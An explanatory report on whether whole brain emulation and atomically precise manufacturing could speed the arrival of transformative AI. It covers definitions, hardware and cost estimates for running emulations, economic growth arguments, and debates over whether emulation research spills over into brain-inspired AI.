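# Whole brain emulation and atomically precise manufacturing as possible accelerants of transformative AI this century

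## What are the two technologies, and what counts as transformative AI?

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is a proposed technique for scanning a particular brain in fine detail and running a working copy of it on a computer. Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is a proposed way of making products with machines billionths of a metre across, which would join molecules so that every atom is where the design specifies. Nobody has yet emulated a whole brain or built an APM factory. AI forecasters are interested in both because either might hasten transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. WBE might do so by supplying digital minds or knowledge of how brains compute, and APM mainly by making computers far cheaper.

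### Transformative AI

The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organisation that has called itself Coefficient Giving since November 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who ran it at the time, gave two definitions in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). On the short one, AI is transformative if it "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Karnofsky thought this left a great deal to judgment, so he added a longer version. Under that one a system qualifies by meeting any of these conditions:

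- It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that goes on to be the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and for roughly what people cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the main driver, for instance as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon.

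Neither version strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky expected that anything meeting the long one would quite likely meet the short one too.

Readers tend to underestimate how big a change "transformative AI" means. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, partly blamed talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. He added that developments in AI might more or less lock in the transition well before most of its effects appear, much as the industrial revolution's eventual effects may already have been inevitable by 1810. A forecast date for transformative AI is therefore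 a date for the systems, and the world may be transformed some time later.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, usually means a machine that could do any intellectual task a person can. It is defined by ability, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects, as LessWrong's *Transformative AI* points out. A system that reads the scientific literature, thinks up hypotheses and designs experiments might transform the world while lacking many ordinary human abilities. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky named a system of about this kind PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", and he built his later forecasts around it. Conversely, a machine that equalled a person at everything would change rather little if each copy cost a billion dollars a year to run, and the cost clause in Karnofsky's second condition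 would exclude it.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four definitions of transformative AI then in use and found them all somewhat ambiguous. It is unclear, for example, exactly what counts as economically useful work, or as a radical change in welfare or power. Forecasters who give different dates for transformative AI may therefore partly be disagreeing about what the term means.

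### Whole brain emulation

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe a process that comes down to four steps.

1. Record. While the animal is alive, researchers measure the activity of its neurons, either with electrodes or with microscopes that pick up fluorescent markers of cell activity.
2. Map. After death they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices that are often only tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), and image the slices. Software then traces the neurons and the synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, and people correct its mistakes. The finished map is a connectome.
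3. Model. Researchers write equations for the neurons and synapses, wire them up as the connectome dictates, and adjust the unknown quantities until the model's activity matches the recordings.
4. Run. They connect the model to a simulated or robotic body, so that sensory signals reach it and its output produces movement, and compare its behaviour with the original's.

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), the standard earlier account, listed three capabilities: scanning a brain, interpreting the scan, and simulating the result. Zanichelli and colleagues treat recording from the living brain as a separate capability because a wiring diagram leaves many properties of the neurons undetermined. They count a model as "whole" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the brain it copies.

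Both reports distinguish emulation, which reproduces a system's behavior through the same internal causes, from simulation, which need only reproduce the behavior. In Sandberg and Bostrom's stricter definition, a system's state x changes from one moment to the next by a rule f that also takes the input I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is some function of that state. A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if the same inputs lead to the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states.

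Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain. A true emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

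The strict definition is too demanding in one respect, because brains very probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow, so even an excellent copy would drift from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy behaves as the original might have.

Emulation is appealing as a route to machine intelligence partly because its builders might not need a theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that builders need a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part responds to the others, and that thinking will then emerge even if no one understands how. They concede that in practice builders need some functional understanding, if only to know which data to collect and how to test the result.

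How much an emulation could do depends on what it copies. Sandberg and Bostrom set out a series of increasingly demanding success criteria. A species-generic emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn, but does not reproduce a particular person. An individual emulation keeps most of the memories and skills of one person's brain. At the next level, an emulation can fill a social role, such as performing every task in some job that people normally do. These differences matter considerably for the economy, because an individual emulation of an engineer would arrive already trained, while a generic one would presumably have to learn engineering from a much lower starting point. Being conscious and being the same person as the original are further criteria, but an emulation would not have to meet them to do a job.

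### Whether an emulation is transformative AI

Writers differ on whether to class emulation as a form of AI. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, treats it as one of three main paths to AGI, alongside AI that programmers design from the ground up and neuromorphic AI, which borrows certain features of the brain's architecture without copying any one brain. Eth places a simulated generic brain somewhere between neuromorphic AI and emulation. Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021) is about computer simulations of specific people, perhaps made by emulating their brains, and he treats these as a separate technology from advanced AI. According to the EA Forum's *Digital person*, he considers their emergence a transformative development in its own right. In his view, they could set off the same feedback loop as PASTA, in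 which more minds produce more ideas, which in turn produce more minds.

However, the 2016 wording does not exclude emulations. Neither definition depends on how a system works internally or whether it has feelings. Thousands of emulated scientists, running at about the cost of human scientists, could meet Karnofsky's first condition and, with enough hardware, his second. A single emulation running on a supercomputer at a hundredth of human speed would meet neither. Under this wording, therefore, emulation can be a route to transformative AI as well as an aid to it, provided that the emulations are capable, affordable and numerous.

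If cheap emulations count as transformative AI, they cannot arrive before it. Anyone who asks whether emulation or transformative AI will come first must therefore mean transformative AI that is not derived from a scanned brain.

### Atomically precise manufacturing

The ribosomes in every living cell do something like APM. A ribosome is a few tens of nanometres across. It reads a strand of genetic instructions and joins amino acids one at a time in the order given, producing a protein with a definite atomic structure. APM would extend this principle to stronger materials and to products of any size.

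Eric Drexler, the engineer who originated the idea of atomically precise manufacturing, describes the process in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*. In his account, nanoscale machinery holds reactive molecules and brings them together with a precision of about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of a small atom, so that they bond at the chosen spot. This step is called mechanosynthesis. Other machines then join the small pieces into larger ones. He insists that the popular picture of tiny fingers picking up single atoms is wrong.

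In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, Snodin (2022) found that people use the term APM rather vaguely and divided it into three grades.

| Grade | What it means | Known example |
|---|---|---|
| Core APM | Nanoscale machines, themselves atomically precise, mechanically put small molecules together into useful products that are precise to the atom | The ribosome |
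| Complex APM | Core APM with intricate and very stiff machinery that works in a vacuum, performs many operations a second, and feeds progressively larger assembly systems | None |
| Consequential APM | Complex APM that makes a wide range of complex, very high-performance products for $1,000 per kilogram or less, with each kilogram of machinery turning out a kilogram of product in 3 days or less | None |

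Atomically precise manufacturing could be fast because a stiff machine that moves only a tiny distance can repeat its motion very often, and because a trillion machines, each a thousandth of a millimetre on a side, would fit into a cubic centimetre. Prices would be low if the machinery could use cheap raw materials and make more of itself. If each factory built a copy of itself every 3 days, one factory would become about a thousand in a month.

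Drexler's figures are more ambitious, at $1 per kilogram or less and a kilogram of product per kilogram of machinery within 3 hours. Snodin set a much lower bar because he thought meeting it would be more than enough to make the technology extremely important. The distinction between grades is useful because the ribosome proves only that core APM is possible, and scientists still dispute whether the higher grades are possible.

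Snodin also uses the wider term "advanced nanotechnology" for any technology built on nanoscale machinery that could roughly match the output of consequential APM, even if its parts were less stiff or it relied less on mechanical positioning. He guessed that if such a technology existed in 2040, there would be about an 80% chance that it would look unlike complex APM.

Very little of what companies and laboratories now call nanotechnology is atomically precise manufacturing (APM). The word loosely covers research on things between about 1 and 100 nanometres in size. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Open Philanthropy, 2015) gives three examples of nanotechnology that falls short of APM: carbon nanotubes, DNA origami (strands of DNA that fold themselves into a planned shape), and the scanning tunnelling microscope, whose atom-sharp tip can image and move single atoms. None of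 them allows programmable manufacture of objects large enough to see, although researchers hope that DNA structures or microscope tips might be a starting point. The US government budgeted more than $1.5 billion for its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2015, but the country had no programme focused on APM.

### How the two ideas reached AI forecasting

The physicist Richard Feynman speculated about building directly with atoms in his lecture *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*. Drexler argued in a 1981 paper that protein design would open a path to machines that position molecules. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* made the idea famous. It described self-copying "assemblers" that might become "grey goo" if they ran out of control. By *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book that grew out of his doctoral work, he had replaced the roaming assemblers with factories, but the older picture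 persisted. According to Foresight Institute's *Atomically precise manufacturing as the future of nanotechnology*, several leading scientists cited it when they distanced themselves from APM around the time of the national initiative. Drexler argued for APM again in *Radical Abundance* (2013).

Emulation, or "uploading", had long appeared in science fiction before the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held a two-day workshop on it in May 2007. The guests included Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, both known for their work on molecular manufacturing. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote a roadmap from that workshop in 2008, in which they noted that molecular nanotechnology would speed up emulation and that AI might overtake it. In a 2016 essay, Karnofsky listed atomically precise manufacturing among the developments that might rival transformative AI in importance, and suggested that unexpectedly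 strong progress in AI could hasten almost all of them. A year later, Eth put nanotechnology, neuroscience and AI research on a single map of paths to AGI.

### The proposed routes

Between them these writers describe five ways in which emulation or APM could bring transformative AI sooner:

- Emulations become cheap and capable enough to do the work of scientists and other workers, and so are transformative AI themselves.
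- Emulations work as AI researchers and build some other kind of AI earlier than people would have.
- Research towards emulation falls short of a working copy but reveals how brains compute, and developers use the knowledge to build neuromorphic AI.
- APM, or another advanced nanotechnology, makes computers much cheaper and more powerful, which gives AI developers more computation to work with.
- The same manufacturing methods yield instruments, such as nanoscale probes, that record a living brain in enough detail to help with emulation or neuromorphic AI.

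## How could a finished brain emulation bring transformative AI sooner?

Finished emulations might themselves be transformative AI. If they were too expensive for that, they might still help build another kind of AI. The argument for both outcomes has four steps, each of which depends on something nobody has yet demonstrated.

1. An emulation can do a skilled job. For this it must keep the original person's training and go on learning, since a research project lasts months.
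2. Its operators can copy it like any other file. Each copy needs a computer to run on, and the computer must cost less than the copy's work is worth.
3. They can run it faster than a human brain. This needs hardware that can work through a second of brain activity in much less than a second.
4. More and faster minds bring better AI sooner. This holds only if AI research is short of researchers, rather than short of chips for experiments, and if existing AI systems cannot do the same research for less.

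### Karnofsky's duplicator

Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* uses a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* to explain the effects of copying people. A person walks in and two identical people walk out, with the same memories and skills. Each copy costs something, but the number of copies is unlimited. Karnofsky pointed out that much of today's economy revolves around a few people who are hard to replace and never have enough time. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, the biologist who co-invented the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could investigate every idea she has had to put aside, and others could retrain as physicists or computer scientists.

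The effect on growth comes from a feedback loop. People have ideas, ideas raise output, and for most of history higher output supported more people, who had more ideas. Economic models that include the whole loop predict accelerating growth. Karnofsky thinks this fits the past 5,000 years reasonably well, although he acknowledges that this is debated. The loop broke when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. The duplicator would restore it, because people could again turn output into more people.

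Karnofsky gives a toy example in which a hundred people make 100 units of goods a year, every ten units pay for one new copy, and the group's ideas raise productivity by 5%. The next year 110 people make about 115 units, which pays for 11 more copies. The growth rate rises, slowly at first and then explosively. He suggests that the real economy, which has lately doubled every few decades, could double every year or every month until it approached the limits of natural resources. He adds in a footnote that ideas may get harder to find, in which case progress speeds up only if the number of minds grows faster than the difficulty does.

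In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky suggests that simulated people, whom he calls "digital people", might also run thousands or millions of times faster than humans. A digital person could make hundreds of temporary copies to try different approaches to a problem, then keep and copy the most successful one. Digital people would lack bodies, but Karnofsky thinks that they could design computers and use robots to mine the metal, build the machines and make solar panels. They could therefore increase the supply of computers, and with it their own numbers.

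If this reasoning is right, an AI laboratory with one good emulation of its best researcher could assign a copy to every promising idea. Karnofsky mostly expected AI to lead to emulation instead. In Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, the series that includes both essays, he argues that advances in AI could quickly lead to digital people. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman did consider using emulations to build AI. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on their joint work, Salamon described emulation as "not a stable resting point", but thought it might help people build safe AI.

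### Hanson's economy of emulations

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, reaches a similar conclusion by a different mechanism in *Brain emulation economies* (2015). He argues that an industrial economy can build machines quickly, but the number of skilled workers grows slowly, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. Growth has therefore depended mostly on innovation. If factories could make emulations as fast as they make machines, labour and capital would grow together, and returns wouldn't diminish until land or raw materials ran short. Hanson thinks such an economy might double in a month, a week or even less.

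He also estimates that the economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years among foragers, every thousand years among farmers, and every fifteen years recently. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he combines this trend with the time that present-day factories take to produce their own mass in goods, and arrives at a doubling time of a few weeks for an emulation economy. Three eras are weak evidence for any particular number. His argument about diminishing returns is stronger because it requires only that emulations can replace workers and are cheap to make.

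Copying would also lower the cost of training per worker, because a firm could train one emulation for a job and then make a million copies of it. Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most work, starting at the beginning of a working day and ending or retiring when it is over. He predicts that competition among so many copies would push nearly all wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. Once that rent was well below what a human needs to live on, emulations would quickly dominate the economy.

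Karnofsky argues that growth accelerates because more minds have more ideas. Hanson expects innovation to matter less to an emulation economy than to ours, and he thinks the high speed of emulated minds would add little to growth. The economy he describes could therefore transform the world without advancing AI research much. He also assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human-level ability when emulations arrived. Progress in AI since 2016 has made this assumption very hard to believe.

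### Why one emulation needs thousands of chips

Both arguments assume that emulations are cheap to run. In the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder (2026), a member of the online forum LessWrong, estimated that early emulations would be extremely expensive. The estimates start from hardware figures by Zanichelli and colleagues. They are rough because Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote most of the memo's appendices, including the one that calculates the number of chips, but the main steps are simple enough to redo by hand.

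A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. In the model that djbinder uses, a computer updates each of them 10,000 times for every second of brain activity. At human speed, this takes about 3.5 million FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) for each neuron and 80,000 for each synapse. Simulating the whole brain takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 98% of it for synapses. The Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, can do about 67 trillion FLOP/s of this kind of arithmetic. It runs AI models much faster, but only because it has special circuits for multiplying large matrices, which don't help with simulating a brain. The arithmetic alone would therefore require about 209,000 H100s.

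Moving the data would be harder still. Each synapse takes 16 bytes, so reading every synapse 10,000 times a second means moving about 27 billion gigabytes a second. Even a program that reused data cleverly would need 400,000 to a million H100s.

Nearly all of that effort would be wasted, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so nothing has happened in more than 99.9% of the updates. A better program would update a synapse only when a signal reached it, calculating in one step how the synapse had changed since the previous signal. This might cut the work on synapses by a factor of 800. The saving for the whole simulation is smaller, at 10- to 50-fold, because neurons still need continuous updating and the chips handle scattered events poorly. Less precise arithmetic would save another factor of two.

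Memory then becomes the bottleneck. A silent synapse needs no arithmetic, but the computer still has to store its strength, connections and recent history for the next signal. Long-term plasticity, by which the brain learns, roughly doubles the amount to store. djbinder thinks an emulation without it would behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes, so leaving it out is hardly an option for a researcher. The total is around 3.5 million gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation needs roughly 40,000 H100s, even though about 5,000 could do the arithmetic.

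The estimates range from 10,000 to 40,000 H100s' worth of computing power, with 20,000 as the central estimate. The central and lower figures assume that programmers could delete many of the weakest synapses without ruining the emulation, which nobody has shown for a detailed brain simulation. Including cells other than neurons might raise the total. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, noted that glial cells, which support the neurons, change too slowly to need much computation but might need more memory.

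Zanichelli and colleagues also conclude that memory capacity and the connections between chips, rather than processing power, are the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains. More memory per chip would, on its own, cut the central estimate only about fourfold, to around 5,000 H100s, because processing power would then become the limit.

### How fast an emulation could run

Hanson expects emulations to typically run at about 1,000 times human speed, with cost proportional to speed between a millionth and a million times human speed. On djbinder's figures, emulations on present-day chips would not typically run that fast, and their cost would not be proportional to speed across that range.

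The simulation advances in steps of 100 microseconds of brain time. Every chip must finish its share of a step and exchange signals with the others before any can start the next. At human speed, the chips have 100 microseconds to complete each step. If 20,000 chips share the brain, each simulates about 4.3 million neurons, and calculating their activity takes about 11 microseconds per step. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds per step, which leaves nine for communication. At ten times human speed, they have 10 microseconds, which is less than the calculation alone takes.

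Adding chips would reduce the time spent on arithmetic but make each emulation more expensive. Beyond about 100 times human speed, adding chips would no longer be enough, because each step would have to finish within a microsecond, which is about how long a single message takes to cross the network and return. Running thousands of times faster than a human would require a much simpler model of the brain or very different hardware.

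Even fivefold speed is far beyond what anyone has achieved. The largest simulation that djbinder cites ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips in 2024, at about 1/120 of real time. An emulation at five times human speed would run 600 times faster and use more complicated neurons.

Slowing an emulation down would save less than Hanson supposed. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, he calculated that memory would become the main cost only at extremely slow speeds, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth of human speed. On the newer figures, it is already the main cost at human speed. A very slow emulation might be able to keep most of its brain on cheaper storage, which may explain part of the difference, but an emulated researcher who had to keep up with human colleagues could not. Speeding an emulation up from one to five times human speed would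 cost almost nothing extra, because the chips needed for its memory have spare arithmetic capacity.

### What an hour of emulated work costs

Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so djbinder puts the cost of an emulation at about $40,000 an hour, with a full range of $20,000 to $80,000. Running one continuously for a year would cost about $350 million. An hour of work would cost $40,000 at human speed or, in the best case, $8,000 at five times human speed. A senior knowledge worker costs around $200 an hour, so the emulation is 40 to 200 times as expensive.

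The growth that Hanson and Karnofsky describe could not begin at these prices. An emulation that did $200-an-hour work at five times human speed would earn $1,000 for every $40,000 of rent, so no firm would pay for a second one. A few people might be worth copying anyway. At that speed, the rent comes to $8,000 per hour of human work, or $16 million for a working year of 2,000 hours, and some of the scarce people in Karnofsky's examples earn more than that. An AI company might pay as much for another copy of an irreplaceable researcher, if it could find one who was willing to have their brain sliced and scanned. But a handful of exceptional researchers would not amount to a workforce that grows as fast as factories can make chips.

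These prices also hold only if the emulation works properly. djbinder points out that drugs and small genetic differences noticeably change how people think, and worries that a slightly inaccurate emulation might be "effectively drunk or insane". Such an error might not show up in a short test but would probably ruin a months-long research project.

Emulations look even more expensive when compared with AI systems. A language model needs about 3,000 tokens (fragments of words) to write a 2,000-word memo, which costs a few cents at djbinder's assumed price of $10 to $30 per million tokens for a leading model. An emulated person would need several hours at $40,000 an hour, or about a million times as much. This comparison exaggerates the difference for research, because a model working on a hard problem may produce far more text than appears in its final answer.

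It is fairer to compare the emulation with other uses of the same chips. With 20,000 H100s, a company could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once, if each copy took 8 to 16 chips. If future models needed 100 chips each, it could still run 200. To justify its hardware, an emulated researcher would have to be more useful than all of those copies together, and more useful than any AI experiments the company could have run on the chips instead. An emulation that takes 20,000 chips away from AI research might easily slow the research down.

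### Fifty emulations or a million

*AI 2027*, a set of forecasts about AI that djbinder relies on, puts the world's stock of AI computing power at 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. If 1% of this, or a million H100-equivalents, went to emulated AI researchers at 20,000 each, it would run 50 emulations. Even the whole stock would run only 5,000. The 50 emulations, running at five times human speed, would do the work of 250 researchers for about $17.5 billion a year, or $70 million per researcher. Long hours would help somewhat. Hanson imagines emulations working perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day, which without weekends or holidays is about twice a normal working year.

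The result is very different if a much simpler program is enough. In a 2020 report, Joe Carlsmith gave 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as his central estimate of the computation needed to match the brain's cognitive work. One H100 reaches about this speed on the matrix arithmetic that AI models use. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s were enough for an emulation, the same million chips would run about a million emulations, at $2 an hour each.

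| H100-equivalents per emulation | What this assumes | Emulations on 1 million H100-equivalents | Cost per hour of running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | No synapses deleted | 25 | $80,000 |
| 20,000 | Central estimate, with some synapses deleted | 50 | $40,000 |
| 10,000 | Many synapses deleted | 100 | $20,000 |
| 100 | Same price as a $200-an-hour worker, at human speed | 10,000 | $200 |
| 1 | Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough | About 1 million | $2 |

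Two hundred and fifty extra researchers would be useful to AI developers but would hardly start a new industrial revolution, whereas a million researchers who each cost a hundredth of a senior worker's wage probably would. The million would come close to meeting Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI by themselves. So whether emulation could bring transformative AI sooner depends largely on this 20,000-fold difference in hardware. Hanson's condition for emulations to take over the whole economy is stricter still. Chips would also have to become cheaper, because at $2 an hour, running an emulation continuously costs $48 a day, more than many people live on.

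There are two reasons to doubt the figure of a million. First, Carlsmith's estimate is about arithmetic, whereas the main limit on an emulation is memory. A single H100 holds 80 gigabytes, and the central estimate for each brain is about 2 million gigabytes, so fitting one emulation on each chip would require shrinking the stored brain about 25,000-fold. Second, matching the brain's cognitive work is easier than copying a particular brain. A program that used 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to do as much thinking as a person might well be an ordinary AI system rather than an emulation of that person.

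### Whether distillation could close the gap

AI developers often make models cheaper to run by distillation, training a smaller neural network to reproduce what a larger one does. They might do the same with an emulation. If the brain divides cleanly into regions, developers could record all the signals that enter and leave each region and train a compact replacement for it. A running emulation would supply these recordings in enormous quantities. If the regions are too entangled for this, developers would have to train on what the emulation says and does, which would give them far less information per hour of expensive running time.

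djbinder guesses that developers could distil a person's next few seconds of behaviour without spending a huge amount more than the first emulation had cost. Months and years are much harder, because over that time people learn things, change their minds and return to old ideas. To capture such changes, developers might have to run the full emulation for years of subjective time. On the central estimate, one subjective year at five times human speed would take about ten weeks and cost $70 million. A large AI company could afford several such runs, but a thousand of them would cost $70 billion. There is a moral problem too, since each run might put a conscious person through a year of life merely to produce training data.

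For an emulation to match the price of a $200-an-hour worker, distillation would need to cut its hardware 200-fold if it ran at human speed, or 40-fold if it still ran five times faster. Both reductions are much smaller than the 20,000-fold one in the table, and they may be possible. A more compact program could perhaps do the same intellectual work, because much of the brain's activity has little to do with abstract thought and evolution could use only the learning methods that chemistry allowed.

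But if the brain is wasteful, a network that copies a person faithfully has to copy much of the waste. The more waste a network drops, the closer it comes to being an AI system trained on brain data, and developers who just want a good AI researcher could train one without scanning anybody. For this reason, djbinder thinks even distilled emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work. This seems right if AI systems can already do research when the first emulation runs. If AI progress had stalled well before AI could do research, emulations would be competing with human researchers instead, and a 200-fold reduction in hardware would be enough to make them worth running in large numbers.

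## Does partial progress towards brain emulation speed up ordinary AI?

Research towards emulation could speed up AI even if nobody finished an emulation. AI developers would particularly like to know how the brain learns. A child learns to talk from far fewer words than a language model is trained on, so the brain probably has better learning rules, a better starting structure, or both. Anyone emulating a person has to work these out, since an emulation that could not learn would soon stop behaving like the original. Once researchers publish the rules, other developers can use them in ordinary AI systems.

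Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, thought that efforts to emulate a brain would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they produced even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind. Programmers already knew that the brain is a neural network, that it learns partly by reinforcement and that it handles perception in layers. Perhaps they needed only a few more such principles and could ignore most of the biological detail. Bostrom disliked the prospect because developers who borrow from the brain can succeed without really understanding what they have built.

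### The case that emulation research does harm

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum uses this worry to argue against emulation research in general. The contributor would welcome a finished human emulation, which would be a powerful mind with human values. But they think a research programme that solved between 5% and 95% of the problems would mostly help people building other kinds of AI, and that a programme that makes progress is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish.

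The case that partial progress speeds up ordinary AI rests on what the contributor calls partial brain emulations, which are working models of some part or aspect of the brain that helps make people intelligent. A partial emulation need not speak or think. It might be a simulation of a single neuron that stays accurate for a long time. Some brain regions are much easier to reach than others, and electrical signals lasting milliseconds are easier to study than changes in gene activity lasting hours, so researchers will learn to model some aspects of the brain long before the rest. AI developers can use these models before whole brain emulation is possible, because they can replace the missing pieces with ordinary software.

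The contributor considers several ways to avoid the problem and rejects them all. A secret project would probably leak, because people change jobs and knowing that something can be done helps others do it. A project that tried to copy a brain without understanding it would still have to test models of small pieces, and any tool that can copy a whole brain can copy a piece of cortex first. Leaving out the slow changes by which neurons learn would keep AI developers from getting the rules that govern those changes, but the contributor doubts that an emulation that could not learn would be more useful than an existing language model.

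Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that machine learning could fill in some of what researchers cannot measure. The contributor thinks this would make the spillover worse. Training a half-finished emulation until it works is likely to produce a capable system that is only partly human, and it would show AI developers how to combine brain mechanisms with artificial ones.

This is a good argument about what would happen if emulation research got close to success, but a much weaker one about present research. The contributor, who claims no expertise in neuroscience, thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations any time soon. The conclusion that the research is harmful also requires the premise that faster AI progress makes human extinction more likely. People who reject that premise can still accept that the spillover would occur.

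### Why understanding might have to come before emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that builders could emulate a brain without understanding how it thinks. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, doubts this. A connectome omits the glial cells, the chemicals that spread outside synapses, and whatever information neurons store in the activity of their genes. Byrnes considers it hopeless to measure and simulate all of this in full detail. Researchers therefore have to understand the computation well enough to tell which details matter to it and which merely keep the cells alive. By then they would know enough to build an AI on the same principles, and presumably somebody would do so before an emulation was ready.

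The delay between brain-like AI and whole brain emulation might be long even if researchers already had a complete human connectome, because emulation would raise two problems that developers of brain-like AI would not face. The natural way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip might be quite different from the way neurons run them, in which case engineers would have to translate a person's memories into another format, perhaps with losses. An emulation would also have to cope with a new body, or with none.

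Despite this, Byrnes argued in 2023 for faster progress in connectomics, the science of producing connectomes. He divides the brain roughly into regions that run large learning algorithms, such as the cortex and cerebellum, and regions that do other things, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. He thinks a map of the cortex is like a file of a trained AI model's parameters, because it records what one brain has learned and only indirectly how it learned it. Researchers have already published much on the structure of the cortex, so he expects better maps to help only slightly in finding its learning algorithm.

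The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, and much of what researchers want to know about them is their wiring. Byrnes believes that some of these circuits produce human social instincts. He would like researchers to understand them well before they understand the cortex, so that anyone who builds a brain-like AI knows how to make it compassionate. Most neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms currently study the cortex first. He also wants to keep emulation as an option. If the maps already exist when researchers finally understand the brain, emulation might follow soon after brain-like AI rather than many years later.

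The Effective Altruism Forum contributor is only slightly persuaded, and objects that any research that led to an emulation would have to produce powerful partial emulations along the way. Byrnes would probably agree about the research as a whole, since he too expects brain-like AI to come first, but he claims that brain maps alone add little to the danger. If he is right, a project that only maps brains should hardly speed up AI, while one that works out how neurons change as they learn might speed it up considerably.

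He also expected language models and their successors to stop improving before they could radically transform the world, which would leave room for brain-like AI to replace them. That early stop looks much less likely now than in 2023.

### Eth's three routes and the case for nanoscale probes

Eth also tried to find a technology that would help emulation more than it helped brain-inspired AI, to get the safety benefits of emulation without the spillover. The 2017 comparison sets out what each route needs and how safe it would be.

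| Route to general AI | Main requirements | Eth's view of its safety |
|---|---|---|
| AI built from scratch | Computer hardware and AI research | Middling: hard to give human values, but cleaner in design |
| Brain-inspired AI | Hardware and a conceptual understanding of the brain | Worst: messy, and without built-in human values |
| Brain emulation | More hardware, detailed knowledge of the brain, and nanoscale neural probes | Best: messy, but copied from a person who has human values |

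Safety follows a J-shaped curve as an AI becomes more like the brain. A little similarity makes the AI harder to align, and only a very close similarity gives it human values.

Nanoscale neural probes are hypothetical devices small enough to sit in large numbers inside living brain tissue and record activity within individual cells and synapses. Eth argues that emulation probably needs them because much of the brain's computation happens inside neurons, and neurons also communicate through about 200 less common chemicals besides the ten or so main neurotransmitters. Electron microscopes show fine structure only in dead tissue, MRI images of living brains are far too coarse, and electrodes attached to single cells can follow only a few neurons at a time. A developer of brain-inspired AI, however, needs general principles, which might come from cruder instruments, and can invent substitutes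 for whatever remains unknown.

The probes would still help brain-inspired AI to some extent, and Eth acknowledges that they would bring it forward relative to AI built from scratch. On balance, though, they could make brain-inspired AI less likely to come first, because a head start matters more between technologies that would otherwise arrive close together. Suppose the probes gave emulation a three-year gain on brain-inspired AI, and gave brain-inspired AI a three-year gain on AI built from scratch. Emulation and brain-inspired AI depend on much the same science, so they might arrive within a few years of each other, and three years could easily change which comes first. AI built from scratch depends on different research and might arrive decades earlier or later, in which case three years probably wouldn't change the order.

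This works only if emulation can overtake brain-inspired AI. If Byrnes is right that researchers must understand the brain before they can emulate it, brain-inspired AI would still come first. Better probes could shorten the time between the two, but they would mainly bring brain-inspired AI sooner. The reply also assumes that AI built from scratch is not about to arrive before both, which was a more natural assumption in 2017 than it is today.

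### The 85% estimate from 2011

Participants at a two-day workshop in 2011, held after the Singularity Summit, estimated an 85% probability that brain-inspired AI would arrive before emulation. Salamon and Muehlhauser reported the estimate in 2012 for the summit's organizer, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The participants reasoned, much as Byrnes later did, that emulators would need to understand what the brain's components do as well as have the technology to copy them.

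The group also concluded, by a very narrow margin, that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology. The deciding reason was that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner and leave less time to make them safe. The participants put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14% if AI built from scratch came first.

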